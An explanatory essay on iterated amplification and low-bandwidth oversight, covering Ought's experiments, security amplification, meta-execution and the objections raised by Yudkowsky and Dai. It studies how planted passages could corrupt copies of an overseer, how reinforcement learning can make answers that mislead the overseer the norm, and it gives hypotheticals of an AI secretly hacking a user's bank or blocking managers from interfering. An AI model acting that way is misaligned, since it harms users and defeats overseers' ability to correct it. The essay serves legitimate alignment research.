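Ought experimented with trees and found that tasks of any interesting complexity needed enormous ones. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that in March 2019 the organisation switched participants from producing answers in pieces to comparing finished answers in pieces. In the new setup, a participant who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between an honest expert's answer and a malicious expert's answer about a music review. This limit is about a hundred words, well above what a low-bandwidth overseer reads and far below what someone can read in 15 minutes. These trees also grew large, and one ran for over two months, through 195 assignments,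 without reaching an answer at the top.

Ought (2020) then ran a smaller experiment in which an expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and backed the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Participants who hadn't read the review each judged a single step of the argument, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed.

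| What participants judged | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Subclaims and quotations, step by step | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing the judgements. Three other settings for the deepest arguments gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and the data don't show whether the second level of argument added anything to the first.

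The mistakes are more informative than the averages, I'd say, than any of the scores.

With a more typical cut-off, nine false claims were accepted, and in eight of them participants had overlooked that key evidence was missing. The contract tree fails in the same way when nobody asks about the word "fee". Requiring every step to pass also rejects more true claims as arguments get longer. If people judge each sound step correctly 95% of the time, a true claim resting on 20 steps is accepted only about 36% of the time.

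Ought planned experiments with deeper trees and longer texts. In a later comment on the forum post that announced the results, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), the researcher Wei Dai said that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent.

### Can helpful people split hard tasks?

High-bandwidth amplification assumes that well-meaning people can also divide hard tasks competently. Christiano and colleagues think this assumption is weaker than it seems, because a model can learn from ten copies that together do slightly better than one, even if the arrangement is inefficient. To compare two designs for a transit system, a person could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Copies of a model also have no competing career interests,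 and they can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who admired Christiano's idea but doubted that it would work, challenged this assumption. He imagined agents who know arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop existing when the day ends. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that no everyday metaphor explains. Yudkowsky thought they could do it only by mechanically operating a larger program that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then be useless, because they couldn't steer the program towards good ends without knowing what it was doing.

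Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures, so he aimed to combine weak agents in a way that adds ability without adding those pressures. He said he wasn't relying on good parts adding up to a good whole. He expected that even people who each had little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and he wanted to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which the two of them would predict different results.

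The relay experiment slightly supports Yudkowsky's view, but its ten-minute shifts were shorter than even the shortest in Saunders's definition, and Yudkowsky's agents had a day. The contract example doesn't settle the question either, because looking for a definition is a search, which is easy to divide into smaller tasks. Yudkowsky's example requires a concept that takes longer than one shift to learn, and no experiment by Ought or by Christiano and colleagues tested a task like that.

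### Subtasks that experts still dispute

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, raise another difficulty, which remains even if the task is split well. Iterated amplification, like the other standard proposals, assumes that one person can judge each subtask correctly. In their example, AI agents assess whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to that system. Experts can disagree about this, and their judgement may be systematically biased.

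Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true for alignment research.

Combining the results of the subtasks is also harder than it looks. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. The overseer sees ten favourable answers in both cases. Using copies of one model makes shared errors more likely, because the copies have the same weights and training data and so tend to have the same blind spots.

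In the contract example, one helper who finds the definition on page 143 settles the question, even if the other 39 miss it. A safety assessment has no single passage that settles the question, so someone has to weigh the helpers' answers against each other. To do that, they need to know how the helpers' errors are related, and none of the separate answers contains that information.

### How corruption spreads between copies

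So far every overseer has been trying to help. Suppose that each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious lapse, in which it stops cooperating, and that a task uses a million copies. The chance of at least one lapse is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

One lapse may not ruin the answer, since a helper who makes a mistake on an irrelevant page does little harm. But the overseer at the top can't easily tell which answers matter. Ought concludes more generally that reliability has to grow along with capability.

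A simple remedy for independent lapses is to give each question to three copies and take the majority answer. This fails only if at least two copies fail on the same question, which happens about three times in a trillion, so the chance of any such failure across a million questions falls to about three in a million. Ought planned to use this kind of voting to guard against its participants' ordinary mistakes.

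Voting does not protect against an attack, because the copies that read it all fail in the same way. Suppose the other party to the contract has placed such a passage on page 183. All three copies assigned to that page return the same corrupted answer. The answer can quote the passage, and the helper above is allowed to read it in full. That helper's report then carries the passage to the overseer at the top. If the exchange is part of training, the corrupted answer also becomes a training target for the next model, whose copies serve as the helpers in the next tree.

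A tree that explores enough arguments may come across a harmful one without an outsider planting it, and a larger tree explores more arguments. A high-bandwidth overseer can use common sense because it can read anything, but this also means that a message to it can contain an attack. Christiano preferred to address this by restricting what each overseer sees. According to Saunders, Christiano also thought it might be possible to keep the high-bandwidth overseer, accept that it is insecure, and train the distilled model specifically to behave well in the worst case.

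### Imitating the overseer or pleasing the overseer

How much an overseer's weaknesses matter depends on the distillation step. A model that imitates Amp(M) perfectly produces manipulative answers only as often as Amp(M) would, and training it to imitate doesn't reward it for finding more effective ways to manipulate the overseer.

Models can't imitate perfectly, though, and the imitation loss is a poor guide to which imperfections matter. If the target answer is "$5 million", the wrong answer "$2 million" differs from it by one character, while the correct answer "five million dollars" differs almost everywhere. Ought moved to evaluation partly because a demonstration shows only the intended behaviour, not which failures to match it are worse. The alternative to imitation is to have the amplified overseer score answers and train the model by reinforcement learning to get high scores. Christiano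 and colleagues expected many important applications to work this way.

The model then has a reason to look for whatever the overseer overrates. In a common form of reinforcement learning, which penalises the model for drifting from its starting behaviour π₀, the ideal trained model gives an answer y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ),

where r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that honest answers score 0.7, that a misleading kind of answer scores 1.0, and that the starting model gives one misleading answer per million honest ones. With β at 0.02, training multiplies the odds of the misleading kind by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. Roughly three answers in four are now misleading. A flaw that an imitator would almost never have shown has become the model's normal behaviour.

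Wen and colleagues observed a milder version of this when reinforcement learning made their models more convincing to human evaluators but hardly more accurate. Those evaluators worked without AI help. In his comments in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano says he prefers distillation that maximises the overseer's approval, but by "overseer" he means a person together with AI helpers, since a person alone wouldn't understand what the model was doing. The scheme therefore needs that team to be more capable in every round than the model it is scoring.

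Yudkowsky expected a model much cleverer than its overseers to manipulate them into giving high scores. He thought exact imitation would avoid this problem but would be harder to achieve than outperforming people, because an exact imitator needs all of a person's abilities. Christiano agreed that he couldn't count on exact imitation, and hoped instead to let the stronger overseer see the weaker model's internal reasoning. Hubinger adds a similar check to the imitation version by having Amp(M) inspect M for deception each time the model being imitated changes. He warns that a model already set on deceiving its overseer might still hide it.

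## Iterated amplification with an overseer who sees only small pieces

Christiano proposed limiting what each copy reads to stop attacks from spreading between copies. This reduces bandwidth, in Saunders's sense of the amount read for each judgement, to a few words.

### Making attacks harder to find

Security amplification is Christiano's name for the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of its members. He measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes an agent behave badly. The rarity of such inputs matters less, because an attacker can search for them. He treats independent failures, which a vote among copies can correct, as a separate problem.

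Suppose every query has a complexity k, and a group can answer it by splitting it into strictly simpler queries. The splitting stops at foundational queries of complexity k₀, which nobody can break down further. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If k_A is greater than k₀, the group can split every query until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack, so a successful attack on the group must be more complex than k_A. Christiano hopes that the simplest attack becomes more complex with each round of amplification and distillation, until no feasible attack remains.

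He said the argument still needed a way of splitting queries and a definition of complexity. Someone would then have to show that splitting always makes queries simpler, that the foundational queries are safe, and that a group of cooperative people behaves cooperatively as a whole.

The last item can fail without any attack. In Christiano's example, the group first asks what the user wants and gets a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question seems harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues a possibly mistaken description and has no reason to accept correction. Christiano would have the group ask what to do given that the description is only a best guess. An overseer therefore needs some knowledge of how optimisation goes wrong as well as good sense.

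Even complete success would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. Training can add other weaknesses, which need a separate remedy.

### Passing on text that nobody reads

Whoever splits a query normally has to read it first, so an attack in the text would work before the query was split. Christiano proposed a procedure, meta-execution, that avoids this by replacing some of the text with pointers. A pointer is a label that stands for another message or a copy of the agent, and each message is made up of words and pointers. An overseer who receives "What does leaving [contract] cost?" sees a label where the contract would be.

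The overseer has four options: open a pointer, create a new copy of the agent, send a copy a message and see its reply, or finish by composing a reply. Any message can include pointers that the sender has never opened. For the 200-page contract, the work might go like this:

1. The overseer asks a copy which part of [contract] covers leaving, and gets back [clause].
2. She asks another copy what the company owes under [clause], and gets back "[sum], called [term]".
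3. She asks whether [contract] defines [term], and gets back "yes, in [definition]".
4. She asks what the company owes under [clause] given [definition], gets back [answer], and returns it.

The overseer never sees the word "fee", the figure of $5 million or anything on page 143. The copies she consults work in the same way, and only those at the bottom of the tree see any of the contract itself, a word or two each. If the other party has planted a manipulative paragraph on page 183, nobody reads it as a whole. The system turns [answer] into text by asking for its first character and then for the rest, and it can reduce each character to yes-or-no questions.

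The system never changes an existing message or copy. When a copy answers a question, the system keeps the original, which has no memory of the exchange, alongside a new version that remembers it. Each computation also has a budget, for example a billion operations, and a copy that delegates a question must pass on part of its share with the question.

Christiano considered how meta-execution would handle several imagined weaknesses. In one, an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". With meta-execution, different copies of the agent see the separate words, and the copies above them handle the sentence as a claim that [x] lacks the property [y]. An attacker can no longer trigger the failure just by writing the phrase, and has to get the copies to assemble it themselves. The copies can make that harder by choosing their wording partly at random.

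A bad argument that people find irresistible is harder to defuse, since somebody has to evaluate it eventually. Christiano suggested judging it abstractly, by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and then asking whether the record of that evaluation should convince anyone. An argument that stayed convincing at every level of abstraction would limit security no matter how many rounds the developers ran. He could not think of a plausible example, and suspected that any argument with this property might actually be a good one. That's a reason for hope, but a cleverer attacker might find an example.

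In the comments on *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders describes meta-execution as a general method, so using pointers doesn't by itself make an overseer low-bandwidth. A high-bandwidth overseer could read a chapter of a mathematics textbook and still need meta-execution to work with concepts that take longer than a day to learn. The security comes from also limiting what each copy of the overseer may see. Another commenter concluded that the resulting tasks would be tiny and need an enormous amount of structure around them.

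Christiano has since added a note to his original proposal. He still finds the basic approach plausible, but says it is now clear that meta-execution can't work on its own.

### Measuring the complexity of a query

To define complexity, Christiano imagines drawing a query at random by some process that isn't trying to cause harm. Some of the time the process produces a random string of characters, and some of the time a question about an event in his life. Half the time, it draws one query in this same way and then picks one of the subqueries that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that the process produces the query Q, the complexity of Q is

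k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A query that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that turns up once in 100 million draws has about 27.

The half of the draws that go through subqueries makes it possible to say when splitting simplifies. Suppose that answering any query produces N subqueries, and that Q′ is one of those produced by a parent query Qᵢ. The chance of reaching Q′ by way of Qᵢ is ½ for taking this route, times µ(Qᵢ) for drawing that parent, times 1/N for picking Q′ from among its subqueries. Adding this up over every possible parent gives

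µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The subquery Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this when

µ(Q) < Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

which means that Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the possible parents. Someone who saw only the subquery would then have less than a 1 in 2N chance of guessing which query it came from. With 16 subqueries the threshold is 1 in 32, and since log₂ 32 = 5, each subquery must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

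Christiano's example is the subquery "When did [a] happen?" It could come up in answering whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu, or many other questions. If 64 parent queries are equally likely, the subquery discards 6 bits and is at least one bit simpler than its parent. If only 16 are equally likely, it discards 4 bits, and the inequality allows it to be up to one bit more complex than its parent.

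The size of the tree depends heavily on how much each split simplifies the query. Getting from 100 bits down to 27 at one bit per level takes 73 levels, and with 16 subqueries per query, the bottom level would contain about 10⁸⁸ subqueries. If each subquery instead discards 15 bits, for a net reduction of 10, eight levels are enough and the bottom level has about 4 billion. With distillation, developers don't have to run the whole tree, but they still have to train the model to give the answers such a tree would have produced.

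The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the random process can also reach a simple subquery by another route. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected that he or someone else would find a better one. He thought the right one would probably need to split questions so that any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of questions. As defined, k(Q) depends on one person's imagined habits and nobody can compute it, so it is more useful for reasoning about splitting than for justifying any particular number.

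### What 27 bits and 100 bits amount to

Christiano felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ queries to contain no attack and fairly unsafe relying on 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear. In bits, the range is from log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6 to log₂ 10³⁰ ≈ 99.7.

Saunders converted the range into familiar kinds of input. Readers can check his results by dividing the two totals by the number of bits in each unit and rounding down.

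| Kind of input | Bits per unit | Saunders's range | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 4 | 6 to 24 | 6 to 24 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 4.7 | 5 to 20 | 5 to 21 |
| Arbitrary words from a list of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| Words of ordinary English, judged by word frequency | 11.82 | 10 to 38 | 2 to 8 |
| Words of ordinary English, with 100 letters of context | about 5.5 | 10 to 38 | 4 to 18 |

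The first three rows agree except for a difference of one letter, which disappears if Saunders counted the space as a 27th character. His word counts for English text are too high. Ten words for 27 bits and 38 words for 100 bits both imply about 2.6 bits per word. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon calculated from word frequencies that English carries 11.82 bits per word. He divided this by an average word length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits per letter. Saunders seems to have used this per-letter figure as the number of bits per word.

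English is more predictable when the reader knows what came before. Shannon had people guess a text one character at a time, and estimated that after 100 letters of context each new letter carries about one bit, or about 5.5 bits per word counting the space. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives his bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Language models give similar estimates. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) cites a model that reached 4.55 bits per word, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a newer result of roughly one bit per character. Saunders's figures would require about half a bit per character, which is below Shannon's lower bound.

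Text becomes even more predictable with more context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the models' entropy estimates keep falling as context grows to about 10,000 characters. But a low-bandwidth overseer doesn't have that much context, so the figure based on word frequencies is a better guide. At the size Christiano considers safe, an overseer reads two or three words of arbitrary English, not the ten that Saunders's conversion suggests. Even at the size he considers unsafe, the overseer reads only a sentence.

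The cap limits the number of different messages, though, not their length. Designers could fill a set of 100 million messages with useful questions such as "Does [x] define [y]?" and leave out nearly all other strings of the same length.

### Searching 100 million queries for an attack

A set of 10⁸ queries is small enough for people to test. Christiano assumes that a person can generate a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week, or about 200,000 a year. At that rate, 10⁸ queries take 500 person-years. He expects people deliberately looking for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random drawing would, which reduces the equivalent effort to between 0.5 and 50 person-years, or about three weeks to five years for ten testers. For 10³⁰ queries, the same team would need more than 10²⁰ years even at the fastest rate.

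The person being tested would be a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist whom the designers had briefed on every problem they could think of. Christiano would be surprised if the search found an attack that worked on such a person. He thinks that if it did, the designers could probably strengthen the overseer against it.

If testers found no successful attacks, that would be weaker evidence of security than it seems. A particular query with a one-in-100-million chance of being drawn has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 million random draws. Searching deliberately makes a miss less likely, but only for the kinds of attack the testers can imagine. The testers may also fail to notice that a subtle attack has worked, because the overseer may still sound reasonable.

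### Inputs shaped by training

The random process behind µ is harmless by definition, but the queries an overseer actually receives may not be. An outsider can plant an attack in them, and training can produce one unintentionally if corrupting the overseer earns the model a higher score.

Christiano's measure covers this too. He defines the complexity of a source that produces queries with probabilities η(Q) as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)), which is the number of bits of selection pressure needed to turn the harmless process into that source. A result about random queries carries over to a source that applies little selection, but it is almost no evidence about one that applies a lot.

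Reinforcement learning can apply a lot of selection. In the earlier example of a model scored by its overseer, training multiplied the odds of a misleading answer by 3.3 million, which is about 22 bits of selection. Suppose an attack gets the same inflated score, and the starting model would produce it once in a billion answers. The trained model would produce it about once in 300. If the developers halve the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, training applies about 43 bits of selection, and nearly every answer is an attack.

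A fixed list of permitted messages offers much stronger protection than random testing. If the interface admits only 100 million messages and testers have correctly cleared every one, optimisation cannot find an attack because none exists. But clearing every message at 30 seconds each takes the full 500 person-years, since the faster figures are only for finding an attack.

The list also has to cover everything that one copy sees before it replies, because an attack can be a sequence of messages that are each harmless alone. A set of 10⁸ messages forms 10¹⁶ ordered pairs, and testing them all would take 50 billion person-years. The overseer in the contract example reads the original question and four replies, so a strict version would hand each step to a fresh copy and keep the running state behind pointers. Saunders's definition covers all five messages, but his conversions describe a single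 input. If the five messages have to share 27 bits, there is room for less than two or three words in each.

### Replacing the overseer with a table

If an overseer can receive only 100 million different inputs, designers could present each input to a person once, or several times if the replies vary, record the responses in a lookup table, and then use the table in place of the person. Saunders infers that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could accomplish a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could, because the two behave identically.

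Wei Dai asked why anyone would then use people, if they would only be doing the work of transistors. He argued that designers who could write down how to split every small query could program a computer to do it. Christiano replied that the written procedure might work but be far too slow, and that amplification and distillation could make it fast enough to compete with other AI systems. He also thought that human responses, even to very small inputs, are much more expressive than anything programmers could write by hand. Saunders added that instructing a person is often easier than writing an algorithm. For example, a person can explain what a word means without anyone first compiling a dictionary. Dai found this unconvincing because dictionaries already exist.

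Christiano uses the term "core" for a small set of responses that could generate arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning, and he considers finding one an important research goal in its own right. He thinks that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance it will use an explicit core that people understand and about a 50% chance it will use a messy one learned from humans.

### Three pictures of HCH

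HCH is an idealised tree of people who consult further copies of the tree. Saunders later described three versions, which differ in who occupies each point in the tree and in the reason to expect it to be safe.

In the first version, which Saunders calls Mechanical Turk, Bob does small paid jobs through the online marketplace of that name. He receives a question of reasonable length in ordinary language, thinks briefly, sends subquestions to other workers and combines their answers. The argument for safety is that Bob means well and thinks like a human, and that others can monitor the plain-language messages. This version corresponds to the high-bandwidth overseer, although Bob may spend less than 15 minutes on a question.

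In the Lookup Table version, which has no Bob, Alice leads a team of safety researchers who write down 100 million queries that they believe capture all human reasoning. For each query, they specify the subquestions to ask and some simple code for combining the answers. Trust in this system has to come from the team's expertise, from proofs about how the table behaves, and from demonstrations that it works. If writing an entry takes five minutes, rather than the 30 seconds allowed for testing one, writing the whole table would take 5,000 person-years.

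The Overseer's Manual again places Bob under much closer control. Alice's team writes a manual on splitting questions safely, trains Bob to follow it and monitors his work. Bob acts as a compressed version of a lookup table that would be too long to write in full. Saunders compares him to a translator who can put any ten-word English sentence into German, although nobody could list all the sentences. The number of possible inputs also quickly becomes too large to test. Even at 5.5 bits per word, there are about 10¹⁶ typical ten-word passages, so a Bob who reads ten words at a time has far more possible inputs than Christiano considers safe.

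Saunders argues that the Mechanical Turk version doesn't give enough reason to trust HCH. A tree of well-meaning workers could hand control to an unsafe computation, deliberately or by accident, and no individual worker could notice. He expects safety to come mainly from preparation by Alice's team. A low-bandwidth overseer has little time and information when a query arrives, but the team can spend years beforehand writing checklists, training people and trying to trick them.

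A commenter objected that this gives up much of what made Christiano's approach attractive. The philosopher Daniel Dewey had hoped that a system that learned to reason as people do would cope with problems its designers hadn't foreseen. With a lookup table, researchers again have to notice and solve every critical problem before they build the system.

Saunders partly agreed. He replied that a table can be redundant in a way that a short formal theory can't. The team could add versions of every question with typos, or a thousand sanity checks that raise an alarm when something goes wrong. Bob can do somewhat better, since he can recognise a misspelled question that the team never thought to list, but he has little to recognise when he sees only a few words.

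## What is lost when no one sees the whole task

People do many things well only when they can see the whole task, and often they can't explain how. This is usually called tacit knowledge. A low-bandwidth overseer, who reads only a few words before each judgement, can't use most of it. Critics of low-bandwidth oversight doubt that any number of such overseers could make up for the loss.

### A skill that works only on whole sentences

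Wei Dai proposed translation as the test case. A bilingual person has seen many French phrases with their English equivalents, and has learned from them something like a function f that turns one into the other. She can apply f to a sentence but can't inspect how it works, so she can't write down its steps for a colleague who knows no French. If a procedure never shows anyone a whole sentence, no one can use f.

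The French sentence "Il a posé un lapin à son avocat" means that a man failed to turn up for a meeting with his lawyer. Word by word, *posé un lapin* means "put down a rabbit", and *avocat* can also mean "avocado". A copy of the overseer that looks up *posé un lapin* as a unit will find the idiom in a good dictionary, but some copy first has to suspect that those three words belong together. A translator also judges whether "stood up" or "failed to attend" better suits the reader, and a dictionary gives little help with that.

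Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to keep splitting tasks. Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds of amplification the system might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He wrote that his proposal in effect replaces the human overseer with an "impoverished" one who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

### Recovering abilities from outside sources

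Christiano responds that an AI doesn't have to inherit an ability from its overseer. Once it is running, it can consult dictionaries, bilingual texts and human translators. If it has learned a good policy for using such sources, it can build up as much knowledge of French as a model trained directly on French would have learned. Outside sources carry their own risks, which the AI has to weigh against their benefits. Christiano hoped at least to separate that problem from training the AI safely.

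Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that if the small copies only follow instructions literally, it is unclear why anyone should use them instead of training a model directly on the outside sources. He also thought the original dilemma would return. If an AI learns from outside experts by showing them large pieces of text, it may expose them to an attack that corrupts them, and then learn from the corrupted experts. If it shows them small pieces, it misses the knowledge they can apply only to large ones.

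For translation itself, Christiano's answer is fairly strong. A tree of copies could carry out the arithmetic of an existing translation network, one multiplication per question, and translate exactly as well as the network does. This would be extremely slow, and nobody in the tree would know why the output was right. Yudkowsky raised this same problem, in which well-meaning people operate a program they don't understand. Developers can accept this for French, because bilingual people can check the results.

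Dai was more worried about abilities that safety depends on. He wanted the system to be corrigible, meaning honest and cooperative towards the people in charge and willing to accept their corrections. When he tried to describe how he helps someone in this way, he said that he builds a picture of the user from what he knows about that person and about people in general, and uses it to work out what the request means. Then he looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and keeps the user in control. He could not introspect on much of this, so he doubted that anyone could split it into small questions. A reader with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous, and an overseer who works from fragments would similarly misread requests without realising it. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into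 the user's bank because it doesn't know that the user would object.

Christiano classed this as a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought designers could more plausibly prevent that, since the AI would have to take active steps to evade correction. Dai then acknowledged that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by "incorrigible" and added a note to his post. Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

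The clarification only partly answers Dai's objection. Dai pointed out that an AI that never evades correction but can't model its user well must either refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano doubted that such an AI would be much more dangerous than a human assistant, because modelling the user is only one of many things that affect the danger.

In the same discussion, Saunders described a trade-off that depends on bandwidth. Overseers who see more could be competent but still end up in a system that pursues bad outcomes, while those restricted to a small set of queries could avoid that but be too incompetent to produce good results. He was unsure whether any bandwidth in between offers enough competence and enough protection against bad outcomes.

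### Classifying a picture one pixel at a time

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders quotes another reason Christiano had to think that lost abilities could return. Christiano had played three rounds of a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, who was working on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a judge decides who is right. In the game, two players try to convince a judge about the contents of an image that the judge can't see. One player says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and supports this by saying that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at.

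Christiano believed that an honest player could win this game quite easily. The claims form a tree from "cat" down to pixels, and he argued that amplification could follow the same tree upwards and classify the image without anyone looking at the whole image.

One commenter replied that this works only for categories whose differences the judge can understand explicitly. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike, even when they can't say how the faces differ. The commenter saw this as another form of the translation example.

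The game shows more about checking an answer than about finding one. The honest player sees the whole picture, recognises a cat, and then looks for reasons that the judge can check. In a tree that works upwards from pixels, no one sees the whole picture, so some copy has to know already that pointed ears are worth looking for. People can write down many such features for cats, but they may not be able to write down any that distinguish two similar faces.

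The face example also has limits, because copies that can't use human face recognition could still measure faces. Fifty marked points on a face give 1,225 distances and about 750,000 ratios between pairs of distances. The copies could test every ratio against labelled photographs until they found some that separated the two people. They would need enough photographs to rule out coincidences, but none of them would need to recognise a face. Saunders allowed that a search over possible solutions might recover an ability in this way, and warned that the result could look quite different from human reasoning. The copies may therefore still be able to do the task after it is split up, but resemblance to human thinking is no longer a reason for developers to trust the method.

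### A clause and a definition 100 pages apart

Suppose the clause on leaving the contract is on page 43 and the definition of "fee" is on page 143. The distance by itself does little harm to a low-bandwidth scheme. An overseer who asks whether [contract] defines [term] can find a definition on page 143 as easily as one on page 44, because her copies search the document for her. The designers can make her ask by adding one rule to the manual that tells her to check every important word in a payment clause for a definition.

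An experienced lawyer might not need the rule. When she reads "fee" on page 43, the word may strike her as odd, perhaps because the rest of the contract uses "charge", and she looks for the reason. An overseer who sees two or three words at a time wouldn't notice anything odd. That matters most for traps that no one foresaw when writing the manual.

Now suppose the definition on page 143 applies "unless the context otherwise requires", a common qualification in contracts. To decide whether the definition applies on page 43, someone has to consider what the parties were trying to achieve and how they used the word elsewhere. Copies can find every use of "fee" and check whether the definition fits each one. But somebody has to know what counts as fitting and how much weight to give an awkward case, and lawyers learn much of that from reading whole contracts.

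Without a rule for which passages to read together, overseers have to fall back on comparing every passage with every other. A 200-page contract has 19,900 pairs of pages. At two minutes a page, high-bandwidth overseers would need about 1,300 hours to read all the pairs. If a trap shows only when three pages are read together, they would need about 131,000 hours to read all 1.3 million combinations. One person could read the whole contract in less than seven hours and might notice either kind of trap, though she might miss both. Some of the loss therefore begins as soon as no single overseer has time for the whole document, even when oversight is still well above the low-bandwidth limit.

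### Universality and a core for reasoning

If splitting removes abilities, the scheme depends on whether the impoverished overseer is still "universal". Christiano calls an overseer universal if large enough groups of its copies can become arbitrarily smart, rather than ceasing to improve at some level however many copies are added. He sets aside problems that a group can't solve because it lacks knowledge that more thinking wouldn't supply, including some that an individual human can solve.

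Even very simple components can be universal in a weak sense. A NAND gate is an electronic component that takes two bits and returns 0 if both are 1, and otherwise returns 1. It is equivalent to a lookup table with four entries, yet engineers can build any digital logic circuit from enough of these gates if someone supplies the wiring diagram. In amplification, the copies have to produce the equivalent of this diagram themselves by choosing which questions to ask and what to do with the replies.

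Christiano's "core" for reasoning, a set of responses that could generate arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour, has to include that ability. He notes that some core must exist if humans are universal at all, since the responses to every question a person could articulate in a lifetime would form one. But that set is far too large for anyone to test for attacks. His security argument needs a core closer in size to the 100 million queries he felt safe relying on, and the existence of a huge core doesn't show that a small one exists. He thought finding a small core would take a better understanding of intelligence.

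He also doubted that a small core would contain the answer to a question such as which theory of rational choice is correct. He expected it to contain something more like the procedure people use to answer such questions. In the discussion with Dai, he agreed that a small core couldn't reliably detect ambiguities and errors. He hoped for a core that avoids incorrigible optimisation as the system grows, and that gets better with amplification at modelling the user and noticing ambiguity.

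This is hard to test early. Dai thought the results would become clear only after a lot of amplification, more than a project like Ought's could provide. Christiano hoped for evidence before anyone builds very powerful AI, including experiments that show in detail how complex tasks break into simpler pieces.

### Two harmless questions and an unsafe plan

With a high-bandwidth overseer, developers can leave some hard problems for later. Saunders imagines giving a very competent person a summary of the factors in a decision. That person may choose well without any explicit theory of how to choose. Nobody in a low-bandwidth scheme can exercise such judgement, so the designers need to prepare more in advance. They need rules for splitting tasks, a definition of corrigibility precise enough to check those rules against, and a procedure for philosophical questions that people haven't yet answered.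 Saunders suggests that, for theories of rational choice, the procedure would roughly involve specifying the criteria for a good theory, a range of candidates to search, and how plausible each candidate is at the outset.

The rules have to exclude some combinations of subquestions that are harmless on their own. In Christiano's example, the first subquestion asks for a description {V} of what the user wants, and the second asks what is best according to {V}. Answering the second means taking {V} as definitive, whereas asking what to do if {V} is only a best guess allows for the user's objections.

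Suppose the contract AI has to decide whether to send the supplier notice that the company is leaving. The copies think there is a 90% chance that the company wants to leave and a 10% chance that it is only exploring its options and wants to keep the supplier. Sending notice is worth 10 in the first case and −200 in the second. Asking first loses 1 for the delay but avoids the mistake.

| Question the copies answer | Value of sending notice now | Value of asking first |
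|---|---|---|
| What is best if the company wants to leave? | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| What should the AI do if that is only a best guess? | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |

The first question favours sending the notice and the second favours asking. A plan optimised for the first question would also do better if it stopped the company's managers from interfering, because any change of mind would count only as an obstacle.

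Probabilities alone don't remove the danger. Christiano pointed out that the copies must also represent {V} as a guess about *the user's* values, or they have no reason to expect to learn anything by consulting the user. They also have to keep checking the plan as it develops, so that if the reasoning reaches a step that would prevent a human from stopping the AI, some copy recognises that the step is bad. Even when the task is making toast, Christiano would have the copies work out the pros and cons of each method along with the method itself, rather than ask only for the fastest one.

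Christiano admitted that his original description had been sloppy. The two questions are fine for predicting which action the user would most likely judge optimal, and he objected only to using them to decide what to do. When a participant asked whether a better model of the user or milder optimisation would make the second question acceptable, Christiano said it would never be robustly corrigible.

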